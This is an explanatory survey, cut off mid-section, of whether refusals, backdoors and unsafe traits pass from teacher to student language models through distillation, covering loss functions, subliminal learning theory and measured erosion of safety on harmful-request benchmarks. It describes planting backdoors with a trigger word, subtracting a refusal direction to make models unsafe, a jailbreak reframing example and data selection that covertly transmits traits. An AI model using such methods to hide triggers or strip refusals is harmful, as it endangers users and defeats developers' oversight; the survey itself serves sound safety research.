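# Whether Safety Failures and Backdoors Survive Distillation into Smaller Models

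## What distillation copies and how inheritance is measured

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller, and the aim is to keep much of the teacher's ability at a fraction of the running cost. Language model developers now use distillation routinely. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) lists DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 among the projects that used it to build or improve small models.

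Besides its abilities, a teacher model usually has a trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests. It may also have faults, some of which an attacker may have planted. Whether the student inherits this tendency or the faults depends partly on how much information about the teacher it receives during training, which varies considerably among the common distillation methods.

### Why developers distil small models

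The original motive for distillation was the cost of serving users. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, noted that training can use a huge amount of computation, but a model with many users has to answer quickly and cheaply. They proposed training a large model first and then transferring what it had learned to a small one. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, applied the idea to machine translation. Their best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss of quality, and their students could run on an ordinary smartphone. *On-Policy Distillation*, a more recent post by the AI company Thinking Machines, adds that owners can run a small model on their own machines, which helps with privacy, and can update it more easily.

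Training a small model to imitate a large one tends to work better than training it directly on the large model's data, because the teacher's predictions contain more than the right answer. In Hinton's example, a model given a picture of a BMW assigns a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot". The student learns from those ratios which things resemble each other.

A student can learn from its teacher to recognise a class that is missing from its own training examples. Hinton and colleagues trained a student on a teacher's probabilities for handwritten digits, after removing every 3 from the student's examples. The student misread only 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test. When the researchers raised one internal setting that had made it answer "3" too rarely, it read 98.6% of them correctly. They tuned that correction on the test itself, so the last figure slightly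 overstates the method's accuracy.

### Three methods and their losses

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given the prompt and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and picks one. Let $c$ be the prompt and text so far, $p_T(a \mid c)$ the teacher's probability for the next token $a$, and $p_S(a \mid c)$ the student's. Training adjusts the student to lower a number called the loss.

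In **sequence distillation** the teacher writes answers to a set of prompts and the student trains on them as it would on any other text. For an answer made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$ the loss is the cross-entropy

$$L_{\text{seq}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_S(y_t \mid c_t),$$

which is small when the student finds the teacher's words likely. Kim and Rush arrived at this by approximation. They wanted the student to match the teacher's probabilities over all possible translations of a sentence, a sum with far too many terms to compute, so they substituted the single translation that a search picked out as the teacher's best. For German to English that one translation held about 1.3% of the teacher's probability on average, and the method worked well anyway. Developers can also draw the teacher's answers at random, which, as Thinking Machines note, leads to the same objective as matching the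 full probabilities. With a limited number of draws, though, the student only meets what the teacher happened to write.

**Logit distillation** uses the probabilities themselves (logits are the raw scores from which a model computes them). At each position the loss is the distance between the two models' whole distributions, usually the Kullback-Leibler or KL divergence:

$$D(p_T \,\|\, p_S) = \sum_a p_T(a \mid c)\, \log \frac{p_T(a \mid c)}{p_S(a \mid c)}.$$

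This is the forward KL, and swapping the two models gives the reverse KL. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) explains that the forward KL penalizes a student for assigning low probability to any output the teacher rates as likely. The reverse KL penalizes the student for producing outputs the teacher rates as unlikely, but ignores outputs the student never produces.

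A hypothetical example shows why this could matter for safety. Suppose that at the first word of an answer, the teacher begins a refusal with probability 0.1 and a helpful reply with probability 0.9, while the student begins a refusal with probability only 0.001 and otherwise replies helpfully. The forward KL is then 0.37 and the reverse KL is 0.10. As the student's probability of refusing approaches zero, the forward KL grows without limit, but the reverse KL stays below 0.11. Under reverse KL, a student can therefore drop one of the teacher's less common behaviours with a fairly small penalty.

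Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *MiniLLM*, count this as an advantage. A small student cannot reproduce everything the teacher might write, and training it to do so makes it assign probability to text the teacher would hardly ever produce. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, found that the better choice depends on the task.

In **on-policy distillation** the student writes the answer and the teacher scores it token by token. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes software for this kind of training, gives the usual signal for a token $y_t$ that the student wrote:

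$$\log p_S(y_t \mid c_t) - \log p_T(y_t \mid c_t).$$

This is a one-sample estimate of the reverse KL at that position. When it is positive, the student gave the token a higher probability than the teacher did, and training makes the token less likely. Thinking Machines compare the older methods to watching a grandmaster play, where the moves are excellent but come from positions a beginner rarely reaches. On-policy distillation is closer to having a coach grade the beginner's own moves. In figures from the Qwen team that Thinking Machines reproduce, on-policy distillation took 1,800 GPU hours and reached 74.4% on a mathematics competition test, while reinforcement learning took 17,920 hours and reached 67.6%.

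Song and Zheng (2026) point out in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that penalizing the student's token does not identify a good replacement, and that alternatives the student gives almost no probability receive little direct correction. By that reasoning, a student that never begins a refusal would have few chances to learn one from token scores alone. A developer can avoid this by comparing the teacher's and student's full distributions at each position. Agarwal and colleagues treat the source of the text and the choice of divergence as separate decisions, so forward KL on the student's own text is also possible.

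### What each method needs from the teacher

Sequence distillation needs only the teacher's text, so anyone who can buy access to a commercial model can technically do it. Logit distillation needs the teacher's probabilities across the vocabulary at every position. The common on-policy method needs the teacher's probability for each token in text the student wrote. *Miles v0.1* also requires the two models to share a tokenizer, the scheme that cuts text into tokens, because the teacher scores the student's token IDs directly.

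Commercial interfaces give limited access to log-probabilities. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, an undated thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users obtained them from several GPT-5-series models, in one case for up to 20 alternatives per position, but other requests failed. According to another thread there, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, reasoning models have lacked them since o1-preview. *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, on Google's forum, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned none, although the older 2.5 Flash had.

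These reports come from users, not company documentation, and the users in the first thread got conflicting results. Even in the best case, the OpenAI users could see only the top 20 tokens at each position, while Mansurov and colleagues matched the teacher's top 1,000. The values in that thread also cover only text that the OpenAI model wrote, so they can't be used to score a student's text.

Sequence distillation is therefore the practical way to distill a closed model. Song and Zheng describe partial substitutes for on-policy scoring. One is to train a separate model on the teacher's answers, then use its judgments of the student's new answers as a reward. This gives one score for a whole answer instead of one for each token. A company distilling its own models isn't limited to these methods, and neither is anyone with an open-weight teacher, whose parameters anyone can download. Results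 from logit distillation may therefore apply quite well to a company's in-house small model but poorly to an outsider's imitation of a closed model.

### Refusals, backdoors and jailbreaks

Refusal, the safety behaviour that researchers measure most often, means declining a harmful request. For example, a user asks how to get into a neighbour's house without a key, and the model replies that it cannot help.

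Researchers can also look for refusal in a model's activations, the long list of numbers it computes for each token. Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, using a method from Arditi and colleagues. They ran 148 harmful and 165 harmless prompts through a model, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other to get the refusal direction.

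A simplified example represents activations with two numbers instead of the 4,096 in one of their models. If harmful prompts average (5, 2) and harmless ones average (1, 2), the direction is their difference, (4, 0). Subtracting half of it from the activations for the question about the neighbour's house moves them from (5, 2) to (3, 2), closer to the harmless prompts, and the model becomes more likely to answer. Konig and colleagues used this subtraction to make teachers unsafe by a chosen amount. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) used the direction to check whether distillation had changed a student internally.

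A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Mansurov and colleagues used the nonsense word "BadMagic" as one of their triggers. A model with this backdoor answers normally when asked for the capital of France, but if the question contains "BadMagic", it replies that it lacks the capability to follow the instruction. In more dangerous backdoors, the trigger switches refusals off instead.

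A jailbreak is a prompt written to get an answer that the model would normally refuse. For example, someone might rewrite the question about the neighbour's house as a scene in a play where a locksmith teaches an apprentice. The prompt exploits a weakness that ordinary training left, so nobody needs to have tampered with the model beforehand.

### Worn away, never acquired, or inherited

If a small distilled model explains how to get into the house, it may have refused such questions before distillation and lost the habit during it. This erosion can happen even when nothing is wrong with the teacher. Budathoki and colleagues took three small models that already had safety training and distilled them from larger safety-trained models on harmless instructions. All three students became more likely to comply with harmful requests on most of their tests. Detecting this erosion requires comparing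 the student before and after distillation.

The student may also never have learned to refuse. A developer might start with a base model, which can continue text but has had no safety training, and distil it from a teacher that refuses reliably. If the prompts concern cooking and algebra, the teacher's answers will include no refusals for the student to copy. Comparing the student before and after distillation would then show no loss, so the failure can be detected only by comparing the student with the teacher.

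The student may instead have inherited unsafe behavior from its teacher. Replacing the teacher would help in this case but would do nothing about erosion, so the two causes need to be told apart. Comparing the student's safety before and after distillation can't distinguish them, because a student of an unsafe teacher also goes through ordinary distillation, which could cause erosion whatever the teacher is like.

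### Attack success, false triggers and the control student

The basic measure is the attack success rate, the share of test prompts that produce the unwanted behaviour. "Attack" is a loose term, because many of the prompts are plain harmful requests with no trick in them. In backdoor studies, the prompts contain the trigger.

Backdoor studies also need to measure how often the behaviour appears without the trigger. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) reports this as the false trigger rate. A student that complies with 40% of harmful requests when the trigger is present and 38% when it is absent has become unsafe in general and has hardly learned a backdoor.

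Both rates depend on how researchers detect the behaviour. Mansurov and colleagues trained their teacher models to refuse with one fixed sentence, and at first they counted only responses containing that exact sentence. Every distilled student scored 0%. When a language model judged the responses instead, some of the same students scored as high as 85.5%, because they had learned to refuse in other words. The judge's labels matched human labels on 98% of a sample of 50 responses, so the gap reflects the strictness of exact matching.

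Researchers separate inheritance from the side effects of distillation by training a control student, which starts from the same model and goes through the same distillation but has an unmodified teacher. Konig and colleagues gave both students identical prompts and kept only those for which both versions of the teacher had produced a usable answer.

Comparing a result with a control can substantially change its interpretation. Mansurov and colleagues distilled a small Qwen model from a teacher that had trained on a set of graduate-level science questions. The student trained only on number sequences, yet its score on those questions rose by 3.5 points. A student distilled in the same way from a teacher without that training gained 2.0 points, so more than half of the apparent inheritance had some other cause. Safety experiments need the same control. In De Muri and colleagues' main experiments,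 students of a clean teacher still showed the harmful behaviour about 10% of the time without any trigger, and about 20% after distillation on mathematics.

Konig and colleagues turn the comparison into a single number, the transfer ratio. With $A$ for attack success rate,

$$\tau = \frac{A_{\text{student of modified teacher}} - A_{\text{control student}}}{A_{\text{modified teacher}} - A_{\text{unmodified teacher}}}.$$

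A ratio of 0 means the student inherited none of the teacher's added fault, and a ratio of 1 means it inherited all of it.

In an invented example, a student complies with 5% of harmful requests before distillation. A control student distilled from the normal teacher reaches 15%, and a student distilled in the same way from a compromised teacher reaches 40%. The compromise raised the teacher's own rate from 5% to 90%. Of the 35 points gained by the compromised teacher's student, 10 come from distillation itself, since the control student gained them too, and 25 come from the teacher's compromise. The transfer ratio is therefore 25/85, or 0.29. Without the control student, a researcher would have attributed all 35 points to the compromise and calculated a ratio of 0.41.

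The ratio becomes unreliable when the teacher has barely changed. At the weakest setting for one of their models, Konig and colleagues measured a teacher one percentage point worse than normal and a student one point worse than its control. The resulting ratio of 1.00 reflects a difference of one prompt in a hundred on each side, and they discount it. Small test sets also make larger effects uncertain. On their 100 prompts, a measured rate of 25% had a 95% confidence interval from 17.5% to 34.3%. A student can also be unsafe even when the ratio is modest. The student in the invented example inherited less than a third of the fault and still complies with two in five harmful requests.

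These measures do not require the student to be smaller than the teacher, and in many studies it is not. Konig and colleagues used only 7-billion-parameter models, so their experiment tests distillation but not the added effect of shrinking the model. Mansurov and colleagues distilled a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model into a student of the same size and another of 0.6 billion parameters, using the smaller one to test whether a property also survives compression. Smaller students often start with different safety training from the teacher's, so a gap between the two models' rates may have little to do with size. It is better to compare the student's rate with its own rate before distillation and with that of a control student of the same size.

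## Why a student can learn what its training data does not show

A student can pick up traits from text that shows no trace of them. Cloud, Le and colleagues showed this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), which appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. They instructed a language model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They then filtered out anything that hinted at owls and used the remaining lists to train a second copy of the model, which had not been given the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, this student named the owl much more often than before. They called the effect subliminal learning and found that unsafe behaviour could spread in the same way.

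*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with cats on Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model. The original model named the cat in 3.1% of its answers, a control student in 2.9%, and the student of the teacher with a preference for cats in 91.1%.

If every trait passed this easily between every pair of models, filtering a teacher's text for harmful content would do little to protect a student. Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains why this can happen, and its conditions give some idea of where to expect it.

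### One imitation step

The core of the proof is short, and Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, restate it. Teacher and student start from the same parameters $\theta_0$. The teacher then changes by $\Delta_T$, for instance because someone trains it to like owls. Let $z(\theta)$ be the outputs that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives for some input, and let $J$ be the Jacobian at $\theta_0$, a table of how much each output rises per unit increase in each parameter. If the teacher's change is small, its outputs shift by about

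$$z(\theta_0 + \Delta_T) - z(\theta_0) \approx J\Delta_T.$$

The student is still at $\theta_0$, so this shift is exactly the gap between its outputs and the teacher's. Suppose the loss is half the squared length of that gap. One step of gradient descent with step size $\varepsilon$ then changes the student by

$$\Delta_S \approx \varepsilon J^\top J \Delta_T.$$

Here $J$ converts the teacher's change from parameters into outputs, and $J^\top$ converts it back into parameters. The inner product of the two changes is

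$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S \approx \varepsilon\, \Delta_T^\top J^\top J \Delta_T = \varepsilon \lVert J \Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

A squared length cannot be negative, so the two changes never point in opposed directions, whatever the input. Their inner product is zero only when the teacher's change does not affect the outputs for that input.

Language models usually train on probabilities instead of squared errors. For that case, *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) derives the same expression with an extra matrix between $J^\top$ and $J$ to account for converting raw scores into probabilities. This extra matrix cannot make the inner product negative either.

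The result extends to behaviour if the teacher's change was one small gradient step on some loss, such as a loss that is lower when the model prefers owls. $\Delta_T$ then points in the direction that lowers that loss fastest. If both steps are small, a student step that does not point against $\Delta_T$ therefore also lowers the owl loss or leaves it unchanged.

### An illustration with two parameters

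In an invented example, the teacher and student are models with two parameters and the output $f(x) = \theta \cdot x = \theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2$. Both start at $(0, 0)$, and the teacher has moved to $(1, 1)$. The second parameter represents the unwanted trait, and the first represents everything else the teacher learned.

On the input $x = (1, 0.2)$, the teacher outputs 1.2 and the student outputs 0. One step of size 0.5 moves the student by $0.5 \times 1.2 \times (1, 0.2)$, to $(0.6, 0.12)$. The student has acquired a little of the trait, although nobody could tell from the 1.2 that the trait had contributed to it. On the input $x = (1, 0)$, the teacher outputs 1, and the student would instead move to $(0.5, 0)$, acquiring none of the trait.

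A broad tendency, such as a willingness to answer anything, probably shifts the teacher's choice of words a little on most prompts, as the trait does on $(1, 0.2)$. A backdoor should leave answers to ordinary prompts unchanged, so those prompts are more like $(1, 0)$. If the distillation data never contains the trigger, the student has little to learn the backdoor from. But real networks don't reserve a parameter for each behaviour, and planting a backdoor may slightly change ordinary outputs. The theorem gives a reason to expect weaker transfer without the trigger but does not rule transfer out.

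The theorem also applies only to the teacher's change as a whole, not to each part of it. On $x = (1, -0.2)$, the student moves to $(0.4, -0.08)$. That step agrees with the teacher's overall change, but it lowers the trait instead of raising it. Averaged over equal numbers of $(1, 0.2)$ and $(1, -0.2)$ inputs, the first step still raises the trait, but only by 0.02.

Variety in the inputs also affects how much of the trait the student learns. A student that trains only on $(1, 0.2)$ stops near $(1.15, 0.23)$ because its output already matches the teacher's. If the data also includes $(1, -0.2)$, the only parameters that match the teacher on both inputs are $(1, 1)$, so the student eventually acquires the whole trait.

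The guarantee does not hold if the student and teacher start with different parameters. A student that begins at $(2, 0)$ outputs 2 on the input $(1, 0.2)$, which is more than the teacher's 1.2, so imitation moves it to $(1.6, -0.08)$. Both parameters move in the opposite direction to the teacher's change. In real networks with different starting parameters, the same parameter may also have a different function in each network.

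### Tests in small networks

Li and colleagues tested the effect of a shared start with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Besides ten outputs for the digits, the network had extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher was trained on labelled digits through the ten outputs. A student with the same random start was then trained to match the teacher's extra outputs on random noise. It classified 75% of the test digits correctly, although its training included no digits or labels. A student with a different random start got 9.5%, which is about chance.

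The theorem covers only one training step, and real training takes many. To see what happens after the first step, Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, ran a similar experiment 100 times. At each step they compared the direction of the imitation update with the direction that would most improve digit reading. The two agreed on 78% of steps, but only slightly. Their average cosine similarity was 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. When the agreeing component was removed from the updates, the student still matched the teacher's extra outputs just as well, but its accuracy on digits fell from 55% to 10%. The slight but consistent agreement therefore produced nearly all of the digit learning.

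The student's accuracy also depends on how much the teacher changes. When Zhang and Chen raised the teacher's learning rate, the student's accuracy rose and then fell. They attribute the fall to the linear approximation, which gets worse as the teacher moves further from the shared starting point.

Zhang and Chen also ran a test that resembles a backdoor. They trained a network on digits and pictures of clothing, then trained a copy further with the labels for trousers and sandals swapped. This copy was the teacher. The student started from the original network and was trained only to match the teacher's digit outputs on images of digits. This training included no pictures of clothing, which were the trigger. With a very narrow network, the student swapped trousers and sandals about 41% as often as its teacher. The swap transferred less in wider networks of the same type, and almost not at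 all in convolutional networks, which process an image patch by patch.

They could partly predict this ordering. For each network they calculated the smallest parameter change that would reproduce the shift in the teacher's digit outputs, then measured how much of the swap that change contained. The share was about 11% for the narrow network and almost zero for the convolutional ones. The same calculation in the two-parameter illustration gives 23% for $(1, 0.2)$ and zero for $(1, 0)$.

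Something similar may hold for language models. In Li and colleagues' cat experiment, the student named the cat in 90.8% of answers when the teacher had continued random numbers, 63.1% when it had responded to gibberish, and 34.3% when it had answered medical questions. The last figure is still ten times the normal rate, but the drop suggests that results from number lists may overstate how much a student picks up from ordinary answers.

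### Where the signal is

The theorem does not identify which features of a list of numbers carry the preference for owls. Zur and colleagues proposed early on that a model's probabilities for certain number tokens and animal tokens rise and fall together, so learning to write the number also makes the model more likely to name the animal. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues later excluded these entangled tokens from the training data and found that the student still acquired the trait, according to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026).

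Schrodi and colleagues traced the signal instead to divergence tokens, positions where teachers with different traits would predict different next tokens. They tested this by masking those positions in training. Suppose a cat-loving teacher and an owl-loving teacher would continue a list identically except at the fourth number, where one would write 347 and the other 348. Each such position fits some traits and not others, and across enough of them only the teacher's actual trait fits.

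Blank and colleagues computed a steering vector, a direction that steers a model's behaviour when added to its activations. They derived it in the same way as the refusal direction, but from the contrast between an instruction to love cats and a neutral one. As the student trained on the numbers, its activations shifted in nearly the same direction as this vector. The activations of a student trained on an ordinary teacher's numbers hardly shifted that way.

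Blank and colleagues then removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, which stopped nearly all of the transfer even with the cat instruction still in place. Adding the vector to a teacher with no such instruction produced transfer. In the trained student, undoing the shift along this direction removed over half of the trait. A single direction therefore explains much of the effect, though they do not claim that it explains all of it.

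Their account also predicts which traits should transfer. If adding the vector directly does not make a model prefer an animal, a student that learns the vector should not come to prefer that animal either. Across 16 animals in Qwen, the effect of steering with the vector and the amount of transfer had a correlation of 0.75, and preferences for the four animals with no steering effect did not transfer at all. But this correlation may simply reflect how strongly the teacher preferred each animal. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found a similar correlation in a much smaller model, and it vanished once they accounted for the strength of the teacher's preference.

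### Many weak correlations

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, start from the probabilities a model gives to whole responses. For a system prompt $s$ (a standing instruction such as "You really love owls"), a user's prompt $p$ and a response $r$, they assume that

$$\log \Pr[r \mid s, p] \approx \langle \psi(p, r), \phi(s) \rangle,$$

where $\phi$ turns instructions into vectors and $\psi$ does the same for pairs of prompt and response. They call this log-linearity. Earlier measurements support it with vectors of roughly ten thousand dimensions, far fewer than the number of possible texts. The effect of an instruction on any response is then

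$$\log \Pr[r \mid s, p] - \log \Pr[r \mid p] \approx \langle \psi(p, r), \phi(s) - \phi(\varnothing) \rangle,$$

with $\varnothing$ for no instruction. Almost every response has some small positive or negative score on this measure, even one that has nothing to do with owls. Training on many responses with slightly positive scores adds up to a push towards loving owls.

A teacher given the instruction produces such responses automatically. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proves that the average score of the teacher's own responses equals the KL divergence between its output distributions with and without the instruction, so the average cannot be negative.

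Log-linearity also predicts that, if weak correlations are enough, a student can learn a trait without a teacher that has it, unlike in the owl experiment. Aden-Ali and colleagues took an ordinary dataset of preferred and rejected answers, scored each pair by how much a chosen instruction favoured the preferred answer, and trained students on the highest-scoring pairs. When the instruction was to answer in Spanish, the student did so, even though the training pairs were all in English, according to Syla and Li's *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (2026), notes on a lecture by one of the Aden-Ali paper's authors. The method also worked for animal preferences and an evil-ruler persona. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) confirms that training on selected pairs strengthens the chosen trait more than training on random ones. This is the strongest support for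 log-linearity, because the theory predicted a new effect.

The scores predict little for individual examples. Liu and colleagues found correlations of only 0.05 to 0.27 between an example's score and the student's movement towards the trait after one update. They then sorted the examples into ten groups by score and trained a student on each group for 200 steps. The groups' average scores correlated with the students' movement at 0.77 to 0.85. Group averages nearly always correlate more strongly than single examples, so accumulation during training may explain only part of the difference.

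These accounts agree that the trait corresponds to a direction and that the data contains many small pushes along it. Divergence tokens may be the positions where the push is largest.

The main disagreement is over whether the direction has any meaning in a different model. Blank and colleagues think that once a filter has removed everything meaningful from the numbers, what remains is specific to the model that generated them. In their tests, steering one model towards a trait made it worse at predicting numbers from a different model with the same trait. Aden-Ali and colleagues assume that models share roughly the same $\psi$, and their selected pairs worked across model families. Both could be right about their own data, because real answers contain meaning that all language models pick up, while lists of numbers contain very little.

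The evidence on number lists is mixed. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) treats the teacher as essentially a random network, which would explain why shuffling the numbers destroyed the signal in earlier experiments. But Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with independent random draws that matched only how often the teacher used each number, and 40% to 92% of the transfer survived in their Pythia models and 5% to 36% in their OLMo models.

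### Why transfer needs so much data

Subliminal learning usually takes tens of thousands of examples. A few hundred lists may contain too little information about the trait, or they may contain enough but noise hides it. Chen and colleagues distinguished between these explanations by comparing sequence distillation with logit distillation on the same lists.

To measure success exactly, they changed the teacher only by adding a known steering vector, and they let the student learn only a vector of the same kind. The student recovered the teacher's vector almost perfectly when trained on the full probabilities for a few hundred lists, but it fell well short when trained on the written numbers alone, even with tens of thousands of lists. A few hundred lists therefore contained enough information to recover the vector. The written numbers were a noisier signal because they showed the student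 one random draw at each position instead of the probabilities behind it.

Their explanation builds on the theorem's matrix. Training corrects the student quickly along directions that strongly affect the outputs and slowly along those that barely do. In the two-parameter illustration, with equal numbers of $(1, 0.2)$ and $(1, -0.2)$ inputs, each step closes half of the remaining distance for the first parameter but only 2% for the trait. Long training eventually recovers the trait but also amplifies sampling noise along the same weak direction. By Chen and colleagues' formula, the noise in the trait would end up five times as large as in the first parameter, and reducing it to that parameter's level would take 25 times as much data.

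*Subliminal learning happens at every rank* (Feng, 2026) also found that extra passes over the same examples are a poor substitute for new ones. Most of this research trains students with LoRA, a method that freezes the original parameters and trains a small add-on whose capacity depends on its rank. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief and colleagues, 2026) found transfer only at intermediate ranks. Feng got transfer at every rank, and in students with all parameters trainable, by adjusting the learning rate and using up to a million examples. At high ranks, 40 passes over 10,000 examples produced less transfer than two passes over 25,800. Feng suggests that new examples supply new divergence tokens, while Chen and colleagues would say that they average out the noise. The success with full probabilities supports the noise explanation, at least for a student that can learn only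 a single vector.

### How much shared pretraining matters

A student smaller than its teacher cannot start from the same parameters, so the theorem does not cover the most common use of distillation. It comes closest to applying when a company builds both models from one base model. Kitkana and Arora note that developers also sometimes initialize a student with parameters taken from the teacher. In other cases, the question is how much transfer remains as the two models become less alike.

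Tang and colleagues measured this with small models whose pretraining they could compare in detail, mostly Pythia models with 160 million parameters. Teachers that preferred a particular animal generated numbers, and students trained on those numbers. The researchers counted a run as a success if the student gave that animal a higher probability than any control student did.

| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs (percentage points) |
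|---|---|---|
| Same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different size (160 and 410 million parameters) | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared start is not strictly necessary, since even the lowest success rates are well above chance, but it makes a very large difference. Models that begin pretraining with the same weights but see the data in a different order drift apart by the end, and the median gain falls from 35 points to 6. The gains across sizes and architectures are smaller still, and some of the strongest results between different Pythia models came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

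In on-policy distillation with full probabilities, by contrast, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and same-model pairs had no consistent advantage. But much of this may be ordinary imitation. A teacher with this preference gives the word "bear" a slightly higher probability in all sorts of text, and the student can copy that directly. With animal names removed from the loss, almost none of the preference passed from the 160-million-parameter Pythia to the 410-million-parameter one, though some still passed between copies of the same model.

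### Predictions for refusals, backdoors and general tendencies

For refusals, the theorem is most encouraging when the student is the base model that a company safety-trained to make the teacher. Training on the teacher's harmless answers should then move the student slightly towards the teacher's refusals, even if the data contains no refusals. Researchers could look for this shift in the student's refusal direction before it appears in the student's answers. Training on full probabilities should help, because they show the teacher's small chance of beginning a refusal, just as they showed the word "bear". The theorem gives no such guarantee for a student from another model family. If that student already refuses harmful requests, it is like the student that started at $(2, 0)$, and imitation could weaken its refusals.

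A backdoor should transfer poorly to the student when the distillation data lacks the trigger, so the student should behave much like its control. Transfer should be higher if the prompts contain all or part of the trigger. It should also be higher if the teacher has a high false trigger rate, because the backdoor then affects ordinary answers.

General tendencies should transfer more easily than backdoors between the same two models. Transfer should increase with the number of distinct examples and decrease as the models' pretraining diverges. For small changes, doubling the teacher's change should double the student's first training step. Attack success rates may not follow the same pattern. In one of Feng's runs, the student's probability of answering "cat" rose steadily from the start, but its sampled answers almost never named the cat for the first thousand steps. A test that only counts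 unsafe answers could likewise miss a tendency that is already growing.

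## Experiments with a safe teacher and harmless training data

Most developers who distil a small model want to improve its performance on ordinary tasks. They pick a teacher that refuses harmful requests, often a student that does too, and prompts unrelated to harm. Budathoki and colleagues recreated this situation with three teacher-student pairs, each from a single model family: Llama (8 billion and 3 billion parameters), Gemma (9 and 2 billion) and Qwen (7 and 3 billion).

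The training data was Dolly, a public collection of instructions with reference answers, such as a question about which percussion instruments are easy to learn. Each student went through 11,435 examples eight times. The training combined ordinary fine-tuning with logit distillation. Half of the loss measured how well the student predicted the reference answer, and the other half was the forward KL between the teacher's probabilities and the student's.

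The researchers trained two versions of each student on Dolly. One version was trained with the usual template for chat models, which adds special tokens to mark where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. The other was trained with a plain format that used the headings "Instruction" and "Response" and no special tokens. The main tests gave both versions harmful requests in the chat format, since that is how people would use the models.

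The requests came from four benchmarks. AdvBench has 520 of them, JailbreakBench 200, and SORRY-Bench 440 spread over 44 categories. HarmBench has 1,600, five for each of 320 harmful tasks. Other language models judged whether the student had complied. The attack success rates, in per cent, were:

| Student | Training | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
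| Llama 3B | Before distillation | 3.0 | 7.3 | 26.7 | 12.2 |
| | Distilled, plain format | 3.1 | 6.0 | 27.4 | 29.8 |
| | Distilled, chat format | 5.0 | 8.8 | 30.9 | 39.8 |
| Gemma 2B | Before distillation | 0.0 | 1.5 | 16.0 | 11.6 |
| | Distilled, plain format | 0.0 | 1.5 | 19.2 | 14.3 |
| | Distilled, chat format | 4.0 | 6.5 | 51.4 | 19.6 |
| Qwen 3B | Before distillation | 0.0 | 2.8 | 36.3 | 17.7 |
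| | Distilled, plain format | 1.1 | 3.3 | 34.9 | 17.8 |
| | Distilled, chat format | 5.9 | 11.0 | 41.0 | 30.8 |

After distillation in the chat format, every student complied more often on every benchmark. The size of the increase depended heavily on the benchmark, and so did which model appeared more fragile. On SORRY-Bench, Gemma's rate more than tripled while Llama's rose by four points, which is about 18 answers out of 440. On HarmBench, Llama's rate more than tripled while Gemma's rose by eight points.

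The students did get better at following instructions, at least as measured by how much their answers overlapped with reference answers. Gemma's average score rose from 22.4 to 30.2 in the chat format. But on one of the four instruction tests, all three chat-format students scored lower than before distillation, so part of the gain may just come from imitating Dolly's style of answering. The experiment also leaves out mathematics, code and long reasoning, the kind of material used to train DeepSeek-R1's distilled models.

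### The same loss without a teacher

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals even without a teacher. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) credits this finding to a 2023 paper by Qi and colleagues. It also cites later work that attributes much of the effect to harmless examples close to harmful subjects, such as a discussion of the history of wars.

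To isolate the effect of distillation, Budathoki and colleagues also fine-tuned the same students on Dolly's reference answers alone. Some of their published figures need correcting before the two methods can be compared. For Llama and Gemma, the fine-tuning results on AdvBench and JailbreakBench include rates as low as 0.0096%. This is impossible, because a single compliant answer among 520 prompts is already 0.19%, or about 0.1% when averaged over two runs. As a fraction, 0.0096 is five answers out of 520. The entries are evidently fractions in a column of percentages, and multiplying them by 100 removes most of the apparent improvement in safety.

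With that correction, the attack success rates in the chat format were:

| Student | Training | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | Fine-tuned | 4.0 | 7.0 | 28.7 | 22.5 |
| | Distilled | 5.0 | 8.8 | 30.9 | 39.8 |
| Gemma 2B | Fine-tuned | 2.8 | 5.5 | 53.2 | 13.3 |
| | Distilled | 4.0 | 6.5 | 51.4 | 19.6 |
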